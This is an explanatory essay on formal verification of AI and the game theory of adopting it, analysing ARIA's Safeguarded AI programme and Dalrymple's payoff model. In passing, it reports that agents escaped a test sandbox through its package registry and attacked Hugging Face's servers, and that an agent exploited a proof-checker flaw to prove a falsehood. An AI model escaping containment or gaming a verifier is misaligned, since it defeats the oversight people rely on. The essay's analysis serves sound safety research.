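# Game theory and the incentives to adopt formally verified AI

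## What is a formal verification programme for AI, and whose cooperation does it need?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers have used it on operating-system kernels, compilers and aircraft controllers. A formal verification programme for AI tries to extend the method to systems with machine-learned parts, so that people can rely on a proof instead of a clean test record when they put powerful AI in charge of something that matters. The product, verified AI, is a system that comes with a checkable proof that it meets a stated specification within a stated model of its environment, or with a proven bound on the probability that it does.

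Someone has to produce the proof, someone has to pay for it, and someone else has to accept it. A competitor who does without a proof may reach the market first. Whether verified AI is adopted therefore depends on choices that several parties make, each taking account of what the others might do, and game theory is the mathematics of such choices.

### The parts of a verified system

Suppose the operator of a regional electricity grid wants a neural network to match supply to demand by adjusting generation and battery output as consumption shifts and lines fail. The operator could run the network on ten thousand recorded days and count the blackouts. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objects to relying on such tests because, although a failure is informative, a clean result gives very little confidence about situations the testers did not try. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$,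 Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, give the logical reason. Safety is a claim about every input and every moment, so a single failure refutes it, but passed tests cannot prove it unless they cover every case. A proof can cover every case by reasoning about single steps instead of whole histories. The prover looks for a property that holds at the start, still holds after every possible step and rules out the failure.

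*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is the mathematical description of the environment. For a real grid, it would contain the equations that govern frequency and voltage, and probabilities for demand and equipment failure. Where modellers can't justify a probability, most obviously for human behaviour, they can specify a range of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for all of them.

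The specification is a formal statement of what the system must or must not bring about, here "the probability of a blackout in the next 1,000 hours is at most 1%". It concerns events on the grid, so it has no meaning without the world model. Some software can be specified without a world model. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Hardly anyone would dispute that specification, but it is harder to agree on what counts as a blackout.

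The verifier outputs a proof certificate, which is evidence that the guarantee holds. The certificate is hard to find, but a small, trusted program can check it. A toy grid with three states illustrates this. The certificate is the last column, which gives a danger score for each state.

| State of the grid | What the world model predicts for the next hour, with the AI in control | Score |
|---|---|---|
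| Normal | 99.9%: stays normal. 0.1%: becomes strained | 0 |
| Strained | 99%: returns to normal. 1%: blackout | 0.01 |
| Blackout | Blackout continues | 1 |

The checker computes how much the expected score can rise in an hour. From the normal state, the expected score an hour later is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. From the strained state, it is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, the same as that state's current score, and a blackout keeps its score of 1. The expected score therefore rises by at most 0.00001 an hour, so a grid that starts in the normal state has an expected score of at most 0.01 after 1,000 hours. Because no state scores below zero and a blackout scores 1, the probability of a blackout cannot exceed the expected score, so that probability is at most 1% and the specification holds.

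Control theorists call this kind of score a barrier certificate. On a real grid, the states form a continuum, the controller is a large neural network, and nobody can guess the right scores by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes using AI to search for the scores and keeping the checker small. The guarantee then holds even if the searching AI is untrustworthy, because a bad certificate fails the check.

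### What the proof leaves open

The certificate above applies to the three-state model of the grid. If the real controller fails to rescue a strained grid 5% of the time rather than the assumed 1%, the arithmetic is still correct, but the true chance of a blackout over 1,000 hours is nearly 5%.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to discount for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, then a controller proven to meet its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 hourly steps, this lower bound is about 90% if ε is one in 10,000, and about 37% if ε is one in 1,000. The formula is useful only if someone can justify a value for ε, and the worst errors may come from possibilities the modellers never thought of.

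In July 2026, for example, agents built on an OpenAI research model escaped an isolated test environment through its package registry and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests of the environment had treated the registry only as a way to fetch software, but the agents could also make the real registry send its own requests. Kang and Kim point out that a safety proof for the environment as modelled in those tests would have been valid, yet the agents would still have escaped. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this sort of worry by arguing that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them explicitly. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but the written assumptions may still be false.

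A valid proof does not rule out errors in the specification. If the specification defines "blackout" as the whole region losing power, a controller can meet it while cutting off one district every evening. AI models already make this kind of error when they write specifications. In one case in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for that task, the problem required pairs of numbers with no common factor, but the model wrote a condition that excluded only pairs of even numbers. A program that returned 3 and 6 could therefore have a valid proof. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds more broadly that translations from ordinary language into formal language are mostly well formed but often do not mean what the writer meant.

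The checker and the logic behind it need trust too, though less of it. Kang and Kim report that one release of Lean fixed three soundness faults in its checker, and that an OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of them to prove a falsehood. Developers can reduce this risk by running a second, independent checker, but they can't use it to determine whether the specification is right.

Formal verification is also limited in what it can cover. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025), a study of power systems, uses rigorous proof for small grids but empirical checks for medium-sized ones, because the computation needed for formal verification grows steeply with the size of the system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that existing methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier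 models, although they can cover AI-written code and the software that contains a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that few engineers have been able to use the tools and that verified software has taken enormous labour, but that AI coding agents may change both.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, backs a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes the programme's founding idea, a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only where a proof covers its behaviour. On the grid, the neural network would run the system as long as its certificate passed the check. If the certificate failed, a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees would take over. Dalrymple, as the programme's director, published its first thesis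 in February 2024. The thesis set the goal of a working demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He hoped that success would persuade scientists, and through them companies and states, that it was worth agreeing to use advanced AI only inside such guarantees, and he used a small payoff model to support this hope.

Ammann, who succeeded him, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. By then ARIA had cancelled the programme's machine-learning arm and moved its £18 million into open-source tools for modelling and proof. She thinks timely international consensus on the gatekeeper is less likely than before, so the programme no longer plans around the agreement described in the payoff model. Its first applications are now in cybersecurity, but it still needs somebody to adopt its proofs. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

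### Whose choices matter

Dalrymple conceded that a safe system makes no difference unless it is an acceptable substitute for less safe ones. Ammann applies this point to the certificate, arguing that a proof has value only to the extent that there are parties willing to act on it. For the grid controller and similar systems, there are six such parties.

| Party | What it controls | What it wants | What verification costs it | What verification gives it |
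|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whether to build guarantees in, and how much they cover | Revenue and a lead over rivals; no disaster under their name | The safety tax: money, delay or lost performance | Customers who now refuse AI as unreliable |
| Regulators | Conditions of market entry, inspections, penalties | Few accidents, without keeping useful products out | Staff who can judge a world model and a specification | Evidence that they can recheck cheaply |
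| Certifiers | The attestation on which others rely | Fees, repeat business, a good name | New expertise, and blame if the attestation is wrong | A new service, part of which a machine can do |
| Buyers and users | Purchases, and how much authority they hand over | Performance at a fair price; someone to hold liable | A dearer or narrower product | AI in jobs where a person must now watch every step |
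| Affected publics | Votes, lawsuits, consent | Protection from harm and a share of the gains | Time spent deliberating about acceptable risk | A written risk limit that they can contest |
| Rival states | Their own rules, funding and military use; recognition of foreign certificates | Security, growth and no lasting disadvantage | Lost speed if the other side does not verify | A way to check the other side's claims without taking its word |

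The developer pays for the proof, but much of the benefit often goes to others, such as people downwind of the power station who never bought anything. The regulator also needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system actually running on the grid, while the developer may not want to show that system to anyone. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that a statement is true without revealing why, as a possible solution, but says they need more work before they can be used at this scale. States face the same difficulty, with less goodwill between them. Dalrymple wanted the programme's tools to be open so that different actors could check certificates from each other's AI systems against internationally agreed norms.

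The choices also depend on one another. A developer will accept the safety tax if buyers pay extra for a proof or regulators require one. But regulators hesitate to require something that no developer has yet supplied, and buyers have little reason to pay for a certificate that no authority recognises, so everyone may wait for someone else to act first.

### Players, strategies and equilibria

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the result, taking into account everything they care about, such as profit, safety and standing. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by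 changing only their own strategy, but the result may still be bad for everyone.

Take two developers, A and B, who each decide whether to verify their grid controllers or to skip verification. They choose once, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first; the numbers are only illustrations. Four quantities settle everything in a symmetric game like this one:

- *a*, the payoff to each when both verify
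- *b*, the payoff to a developer who verifies alone
- *c*, the payoff to a developer who skips while the other verifies
- *d*, the payoff to each when both skip

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, each player does better by defecting (here, skipping) whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

| | B verifies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A verifies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
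| **A skips** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B verifies, A gets 5 by skipping and 3 by verifying. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by verifying. Skipping is a dominant strategy for A, meaning that it is the best choice whatever B does, and the same holds for B. In the only equilibrium, both skip and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both verified. Persuading A that B is trustworthy does not help, because A can take the market from a rival it trusts to verify. Getting both to verify requires a change in the payoffs or the rules, such as a fine of more than 2 for skipping.

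A **stag hunt** is a game named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate and by defecting if they defect.

| | B verifies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A verifies** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now a developer who expects the other to verify gets 4 by verifying and 3 by skipping, so it wants to verify. One who expects the other to skip gets 2 by skipping and 0 by verifying, so it wants to skip. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both verify and one where both skip. Both developers prefer the first, but doubt about what the other will do, rather than greed, can leave them in the second.

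A's better choice depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to B verifying. Verifying gives A an expected payoff of 4*q*, and skipping gives 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2, so verifying is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. A developer who thinks the other is equally likely to verify or skip expects 2 from verifying and 2.5 from skipping, and so skips. Skipping is therefore the risk-dominant choice, even though both developers would do better if both verified. In general, cooperation is risk-dominant when the sum of its two possible payoffs, *a* + *b*, is larger than the sum for not cooperating, *c* + *d*.

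The result of the test depends heavily on *b*, the payoff to a developer who verifies alone. If *b* rises from 0 to 1.5, say because a public buyer promises to purchase verified controllers whatever the competition does, the required confidence falls from two-thirds to one-third. Verifying is then risk-dominant, even though the reward for joint success is unchanged. An analyst can recognise a stag hunt just by ranking the four payoffs correctly, but predicting which equilibrium cautious players will choose requires knowing how far apart the payoffs are, which is much harder to find out.

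In **deadlock**, each player defects whatever the other does, and joint defection is no worse for them than joint cooperation.

| | B verifies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A verifies** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Skipping verification is the dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here both developers prefer both skipping to both verifying, so they have no bargain to strike. The result may still be bad if the public bears the risk of blackouts, because the table includes only the developers' payoffs. An outsider who sees two companies skip verification cannot tell from that alone whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock or in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, and the remedies differ. Dalrymple uses these three games to classify the choice between "safe design", which confines advanced AI to systems with quantitative guarantees, and "mainstream"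 AI, which does not.

Some games have no equilibrium in which each side makes a definite choice. In an inspection game, one party may break a rule, and checking takes effort for the inspector. If the inspector always checks, the other party complies. The inspector then has no reason to keep checking, but if it stops, the other party does better by cheating. The equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each side chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

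Other models change the timing. In a leader-follower game, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing that commitment. This solves the stag hunt above, since A can verify knowing that B will then want to verify too. It doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because B would skip verification anyway. In an evolutionary game, developers in a large population interact without needing to calculate their best move, and strategies that earn more are copied more often. With the stag-hunt numbers, verification spreads if more than two-thirds of the population already practise it and disappears if fewer do. In a repeated game, the same players meet again and can punish or reward earlier conduct. The threat of punishment influences players only if they care about the future. The discount rate measures this as the yearly rate at which a player values later gains less than present ones.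 At 5% a year, £100 due in ten years is worth about £61 today.

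## How did the Safeguarded AI programme model the choice between safe and mainstream AI?

The payoff model that ARIA published takes up the last two pages of Dalrymple's 2024 thesis. It has two identical players, who might be companies or states. Each chooses once between safe design and mainstream AI, without seeing the other's choice.

A player who chooses safe design uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until those systems have ended what Dalrymple calls the acute risk period. During this period, AI could cause a catastrophe that humanity can't yet defend against. The guaranteed systems would end it by building up defences against "rogue AIs". Dalrymple supposes that everyone can then safely use AI without the restriction. The sacrifice is therefore temporary, and its length matters a great deal.

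### The race and its outcomes

Dalrymple treats the players as rivals in a race with eight possible outcomes. The outcomes differ in whether a given player wins or loses, whether the world ends up with safe design or mainstream AI, and whether that AI causes an accident or is "aligned", meaning it does what people intended.

In the model, every outcome with an accident is worth 0 to both players, because an accident is so bad that nothing else about the outcome matters. Winning with aligned mainstream AI is worth 1. These two numbers only set the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius.

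A player who wins with safe design gets α, the share of mainstream AI's value that remains under the restriction. A player who loses to a rival with aligned mainstream AI gets β, which Dalrymple sets at 10%. He describes safe design as "multilateralist", presumably because its benefits would go to all parties, and so gives a player who loses to it at least 99% of the winner's payoff. In his main example, where α is about 0.66, the payoffs are as follows.

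| Outcome | Winner gets | Loser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream AI, aligned | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Safe design, aligned | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Either kind, with an accident | 0 | 0 |

The 0.65 conflicts with another of his assumptions, that any safe-design outcome is worth α times the matching mainstream outcome. That would give the loser only 0.66 × 0.10, or about 0.07. His table follows the sharing assumption instead. With 0.07 in that cell, his main example would be a prisoner's dilemma.

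In the model, two players who make the same choice each win half the time. A safe player beats a mainstream rival only 5% of the time, since the rival accepts no restriction. The winner's choice determines which kind of AI the world gets, so a safe player who beats a mainstream rival brings about safe design for both. The assumed chance of an accident is 0.6% with safe design and 50% with mainstream AI.

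Dalrymple calls the 50% "minimally confident". He chose it without evidence about accidents, because it keeps the largest possible error as small as it can be. A guess of 20% would be off by 80 points if an accident were certain, while a guess of 50% can be off by at most 50. He prefers this reasoning to the more familiar argument that two unknown possibilities deserve equal probabilities, because he sees no reason to treat "accident" and "aligned" as interchangeable. His argument is a defensible way to represent ignorance, but a player with evidence about accidents would have no reason to use the number. The appendix gives no argument for the 0.6%, the 5% or the 10%.

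Dalrymple introduces the model as a way to weigh accidents against misuse and lost income. However, it can reflect misuse only in the low payoff for losing to a mainstream rival, because it has no separate number for misuse.

### What the restricted years cost

To find α, Dalrymple assumes that unrestricted AI earns the same amount every year forever. A player who chooses safe design earns a share of that amount, α0, for the first *T* years, and the full amount after that. Dalrymple discounts later earnings at 5.33% a year, which means multiplying them by γ = 1/1.0533 ≈ 0.949 for each year of waiting. He took this rate from the US federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight, to reflect how large investors value time.

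With equal earnings every year, a fraction γ^T of the total discounted value arrives after year *T*, and the other 1 − γ^T arrives before it. The player keeps all of the later value and a share α0 of the earlier value:

α = α0(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

In the main example, the restriction lasts ten years and safe design earns 16.9% of what mainstream AI would earn. Since 1.0533^10 is about 1.681, γ^10 is about 0.595. The first ten years therefore account for 40.5% of the total value, and all later years account for 59.5%.

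α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.068 + 0.595 ≈ 0.663

So a player can give up more than four-fifths of AI's returns for a decade and still keep about two-thirds of their total value. Almost all of the value it keeps comes from the years after the restriction ends, which means the result depends heavily on the claim that unrestricted AI will be safe by then.

### The four expected payoffs

An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The calculations below use the unrounded α of 0.663, which makes the loser's share under safe design 0.657.

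If both players choose safe design, each has an even chance of getting 0.663 or 0.657, which averages 0.660. They avoid an accident 99.4% of the time, so each player's expected payoff is 0.994 × 0.660, or about 0.66.

If both players choose mainstream AI, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.10, which averages 0.55. An accident reduces this to 0 half the time, so each player's expected payoff is 0.275, which Dalrymple rounds to 0.28.

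If A chooses mainstream AI and B chooses safe design, A wins 95% of the time. Half of those wins end in an accident, so winning contributes 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.475 to A's expected payoff. In the other 5% of cases, A shares in B's safe design, which adds 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657, or about 0.033. A's total expected payoff is about 0.51.

B's payoff in the same race is much lower, at about 0.08. Its rare wins contribute 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663, or about 0.033. When it loses, it gets 0.10 if there is no accident, which adds 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.10, or about 0.048.

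| | B chooses safe design | B chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses safe design** | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.08, 0.51 |
| **A chooses mainstream** | 0.51, 0.08 | 0.28, 0.28 |

The game is a stag hunt. If player B chooses safe design, player A gets 0.66 by doing the same and 0.51 by choosing mainstream AI. If B chooses mainstream AI, A gets 0.28 by doing the same and 0.08 by choosing safe design. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to choose safe design, and also for both to choose mainstream AI.

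A would not race even when victory is nearly certain, because its own AI would then have an even chance of causing an accident. A loses more from that risk than from the restriction, so B does not need to threaten any punishment.

In this model, choosing safe design barely reduces the risk of an accident unless the other player chooses it too. If A chooses safe design and B chooses mainstream AI, B's AI will probably win, and an accident with it destroys A's prospects as well. A's choice reduces the overall chance of an accident only from 50% to about 47.5%, and A gives up its even chance of winning.

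The post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that, given a few assumptions, the choice of whether to use nuclear weapons under mutually assured destruction is also a stag hunt.

### Where one game turns into another

Dalrymple's chart varies *T* on one axis and α0 on the other, and keeps the accident risks, the odds of winning and the discount rate fixed. *T* and α0 affect the payoffs only by changing α, so α alone determines which game the players are in. He does not state the boundaries between games as values of α, but they can be calculated from his parameters, as shown below.

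| Situation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 0.989α |
| Mainstream against safe | 0.475 + 0.049α |
| Safe against mainstream | 0.0475 + 0.050α |
| Both mainstream | 0.275 |

Joint safe design is better than joint mainstream AI only if 0.989α is more than 0.275, which requires α to be above about 0.28. Below that, the game is deadlock, because both players lose more from the restriction than they gain from the added safety.

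For joint safe design to be an equilibrium, a player must also have no reason to race against a safe rival. This requires 0.989α to exceed 0.475 + 0.049α, so α must be greater than 0.475/0.940, or about 0.51. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when α is between 0.28 and 0.51, and a stag hunt when α is above 0.51.

With these parameters, safe design is never the better choice against a mainstream rival. Even if the restriction caused no loss and α were 1, a safe player facing a mainstream one would have an expected payoff below 0.10, compared with 0.275 for joining the race. Shortening the restricted period or making it more profitable can create a cooperative equilibrium, but it therefore cannot remove the equilibrium in which both players choose mainstream AI.

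If safe design earned nothing during the restricted period, α would equal γ^T. The game would then be a stag hunt for periods up to about 13 years, a prisoner's dilemma from about 13 to 25 years, and deadlock beyond that. If safe design instead earned more than 51% of mainstream AI's value, the game would be a stag hunt however long the restriction lasted.

The boundaries of the stag-hunt region are curves, and a short enough restriction is sufficient for a stag hunt even if safe design earns little. In one version of Dalrymple's thesis, the written description of the chart gives the region as a restriction of 14 years or less and earnings of 50% or more, as though a player needed both. Those numbers are roughly where the curves meet the edges of the chart. If both were required, neither of the points that Dalrymple places in the stag hunt would belong there, since safe design earns only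 6% at one and 20% at the other.

### Present beliefs and the programme's target

Dalrymple marks three points on the chart. The first is the "current perception", his judgement of what people now believe about safe design. The second is what they would believe after a successful programme, and the third is what would then be true. None of the three is a prisoner's dilemma, so the table below adds a made-up example of one.

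| Case | *T* | α0 | α | Both safe | Mainstream against safe | Safe against mainstream | Both mainstream | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 years | 3% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Deadlock |
| Made-up example | 20 years | 10% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Perception after success | 13 years | 6% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |
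| Reality after success | 10 years | 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |

The thesis gives the last point as 16.9% in the worked example, 16.6% in a caption and 20% in the written description. The inconsistency makes little difference, because α is between 0.66 and 0.68 in each case.

Most of the change in α between the first point and the second comes from the shorter restriction. If players came to expect a restriction of 13 years instead of 30 but still expected safe design to earn 3% of mainstream AI's value, α would be 0.52, just enough for a stag hunt. If they came to expect 6% instead of 3% but still expected a 30-year restriction, α would be 0.26 and they would remain in deadlock. With a 30-year restriction, safe design would have to earn about 37% of mainstream AI's value to produce a stag hunt.

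The second point is also close to the boundary. A player who trusts its rival to choose safe design expects 0.53 from doing the same and 0.50 from racing. If players thought the restricted period would last a year and a half longer, they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

Dalrymple summarises the target as less than 15 years and more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value. Those thresholds are slightly too loose for his own parameters. At exactly 15 years and 5%, α is about 0.49, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 5%, the period would have to be shorter than about 14 years to avoid one.

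### How research could change the game

The programme could not fine anyone for choosing mainstream AI, so Dalrymple hoped to change what the players could gain from safe design and what they believed about it. Research would shorten *T* by speeding up the work needed to end the acute risk period, and raise α0 by making guaranteed systems useful in the meantime. To reach the consensus he wanted, scientists would have to agree that there was a workable route to guaranteed systems, that this route was short and profitable enough, and that the systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs.

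He separates perception from reality because players choose according to what they believe. On the chart, an arrow labelled "Opportunity" joins the two perception points, rather than a perception to a reality. If a technical success convinced nobody outside the laboratory, the players would remain in deadlock. But they would not need to believe everything, since 13 years and 6% is already enough.

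Moving from deadlock to a stag hunt would also make an agreement on safe design worth negotiating, because each player would want to keep the agreement if it expected the other to do so. Dalrymple claims only that success would enable players to agree, not that they will, and Ammann no longer plans around such an agreement.

Each part of the programme answered an objection that would lead a sceptic to expect a long *T* or a low α0. The objections Dalrymple lists are that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that AI trained to meet such a specification would not be competitive, and that the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway. To answer the second, he wanted a controller with proven safety bounds to outperform uncertified ones in simulation, both in ordinary use and when something went wrong. To answer the third, he wanted an organisation to keep using a guaranteed system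 in production.

Success on all of these would still fall well short of supporting the chart's numbers. A controller that balances one electricity grid would show that guaranteed systems can be valuable in that job, but α0 is a share of everything unrestricted AI could earn across the economy, and *T* is the time until the whole world is safe enough to lift the restriction. The appendix gives no method for estimating either number from a demonstration, and no derivation of the 30, 13 or 10 years.

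A later version of Dalrymple's thesis adds plans for joint workshops, extended research visits and working groups with other countries, partly to avoid incentives to race ahead at the expense of safety. In a stag hunt between players in different countries, this contact could help, since each player needs to know that the other has seen the same evidence and drawn the same conclusion.

As of August 2024, Dalrymple planned to keep the programme's machine-learning work in a secure facility and not to release most of its ideas, because he thought success would make AI easier to misuse. Outsiders could still have checked a certificate with the programme's open tools, but this secrecy would have left them with less evidence about how hard it was to train a competitive system that could be certified.

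### The test in Dalrymple's earlier posts

Dalrymple had worked out much of the reasoning by the end of 2022, in posts on an online forum. In his post on "AI neorealism", he asked how to build an AI system that helps to end the acute risk period without creating catastrophic risks worse than the existing ones. He argued that a good answer must be a "strong Pareto improvement" on the default for an "implementation-adequate coalition". This means that a group of decision-makers with enough influence to carry out the plan must all be better off under it than under the default. He wanted to judge this by their actual preferences, assuming they are as well informed as is feasible.

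Several parts of the 2024 model resemble this test. Its discount rate, which comes from financial markets, represents the preferences powerful actors actually have rather than the more patient ones a philosopher might recommend. The gap between perception and reality on the chart corresponds to the condition that these actors be well informed.

The 2024 model leaves out other parts of the post. Dalrymple listed several routes to catastrophe, including AI systems that gradually acquire most of the economy and AI-armed militaries that strike first because attack has become easier than defence. In the model, an accident is a single event whose probability depends only on which kind of AI wins. Because the race has one winner, the model can't represent two armed sides that remain in a standoff.

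The follow-up post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, applied the test to a specific design, which already combined a world model with a verified checker. One of the post's hypotheses was that such checking would become feasible soon enough for a sufficient coalition to gain by switching to it. That condition reappears in the thesis as *T*. The design also included a "bargaining solver". This program would calculate how much each stakeholder gained from each possible policy and select a compromise where no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse. The later assumption that the loser of a safe race gets 99% of the winner's payoff may be based on a similar mechanism, although the appendix does not explain how the sharing would work. In March 2024, Dalrymple added a note to the post saying that his ARIA thesis had made it largely outdated.

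The thesis also set a higher standard than the posts had. With the 2024 parameters, both players are better off under joint safe design once α passes 0.28, so a plan could pass the neorealist test while the players were still in a prisoner's dilemma. In 2022, Dalrymple was optimistic that decision-makers could negotiate the adoption of any strategy that passed, even one that was not strictly competitive. By 2024 he was aiming to make joint safe design an equilibrium, which requires α to be above 0.51. Between those values, both players would benefit from an agreement to build safely, but each would have an incentive to break it, so someone would have to enforce it.

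## How much does that model's conclusion depend on its assumptions?

Dalrymple concludes that a successful programme would create an equilibrium in which both players choose safe design. The limits below show how far each number in his main example can change on its own before that equilibrium disappears. In that example, the restriction lasts ten years and safe design earns 16.9% of mainstream AI's value. The last column gives the limits for what he calls "perception after a successful programme", where the figures are 13 years and 6%. He did not publish these limits. Like all the recalculated payoffs and thresholds in the rest of this section, they come from putting different numbers into his formulas.

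| Assumption | Dalrymple's value | Joint safe design is an equilibrium in the main example if the value is | And at the perception after success if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | 50% | above 34% | above 47% |
| Chance of an accident with safe design | 0.6% | below 24% | below 7% |
| Discount rate | 5.33% | below 9.5% | below 5.9% |
| Loser's payoff under safe design, as a share of the winner's | 99% | above 49% | above 86% |
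| Loser's payoff under mainstream AI, as a share of the winner's | 10% | anything | anything |
| Safe player's chance of beating a mainstream rival | 5% | anything | anything |

The conclusion holds in the main example even if the assumptions are off by a fair amount, but under the players' perception after success, very small changes can overturn it. If players then put the accident risk at 45% instead of 50%, or discounted at 6% instead of 5.33%, they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

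The last two rows may look surprising, since both concern what happens to a player who is left behind. But joint safe design is an equilibrium if nobody wants to race against a safe rival, and a player who races against a safe rival can't lose to mainstream AI. Better odds of winning don't make racing more tempting either. In the main example, a racer who wins has an even chance of an accident and an expected payoff of 0.50, while one who loses to a safe rival has an expected payoff of about 0.65. This odd preference for losing comes from the assumption that the winner of a safe race shares almost everything.

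### How much trust does safe design require?

The odds of winning and the cost of losing do matter to a player who is unsure what its rival will do. In the main example, if B chooses safe design, A gains 0.148 by choosing it too. If B chooses mainstream AI, A loses 0.195 by choosing safe design. If *q* is the probability A assigns to B choosing safe design, A should choose it only if

0.148*q* > 0.195(1 − *q*)

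which requires *q* to be above about 57%. A player who thinks its rival equally likely to do either should therefore choose mainstream AI. In other words, mainstream is risk-dominant, even in what Dalrymple calls the reality after a successful programme.

A needs much more trust in B at the level of perception that would follow the programme's success. Choosing safe design would then gain A only 0.031 if B also chose it, but would still lose A 0.201 if B did not, so A would have to think B about 87% likely to choose it. A programme that achieved exactly what Dalrymple aimed for would therefore create the cooperative equilibrium but give a cautious player little reason to choose safe design.

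Safe design becomes risk-dominant when α, the share of mainstream AI's total value that a safe player keeps, exceeds about 0.71. In the main example, α is 0.66. It would pass the threshold if the restriction lasted just over eight years instead of ten, or if safe design's earnings during the restriction rose from 16.9% to 28%. Safe design would also become risk-dominant, with no change in α, if a safe player could beat a mainstream rival 16% of the time instead of 5%.

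Players would need some trust in each other however good the technology became. Even if safe design didn't reduce earnings, a player would choose it only if it thought its rival was at least 28% likely to do the same.

### How likely is an accident?

The model's conclusion depends heavily on its assumed 50% accident risk. If players put the risk below about 34%, each would rather race than choose safe design when its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if mainstream AI were perfectly safe, players would still prefer joint safe design to a joint race, because half of them lose the race and losers get only 10%.

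Lacking evidence, Dalrymple chose 50% because that guess has the smallest worst-case error. The same reasoning would give 50% for any question with two outcomes, including whether safe design causes an accident. Dalrymple uses 0.6% there, presumably because safe design comes with a proven bound. This distinction is reasonable if the world model behind the proof is accurate, and the first table shows that the main example's conclusion could hold at a much higher risk than 0.6%. However, the equilibrium depends on what companies and governments believe, and many of them think they do have evidence.

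The largest recent survey suggests that most AI researchers put the risk well below 34%. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the research group AI Impacts invited 19,874 authors from six leading AI publication venues in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts asked them how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was about 18% and the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Among the 1,489 respondents in the pooled results, 26% put the risk at 25% or higher, so at most 26% put it above 34%.

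Dalrymple's main example is a prisoner's dilemma with either the average or the median estimate. But this comparison is probably too harsh on him, because his 50% is the risk if mainstream AI wins, while the respondents were estimating the overall risk, including futures in which people take strong precautions. A respondent who thought mainstream AI only about half likely to win, and safe design nearly harmless, could put the overall risk at 18% and the risk from mainstream AI at 34%. The sample is also limited. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and Portfolio notes that it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, whose views may matter most here.

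Some of those researchers are more worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, reports on interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. The interviewers found most of the twelve through their own contacts, and safety researchers are over-represented. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, also considers 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate".

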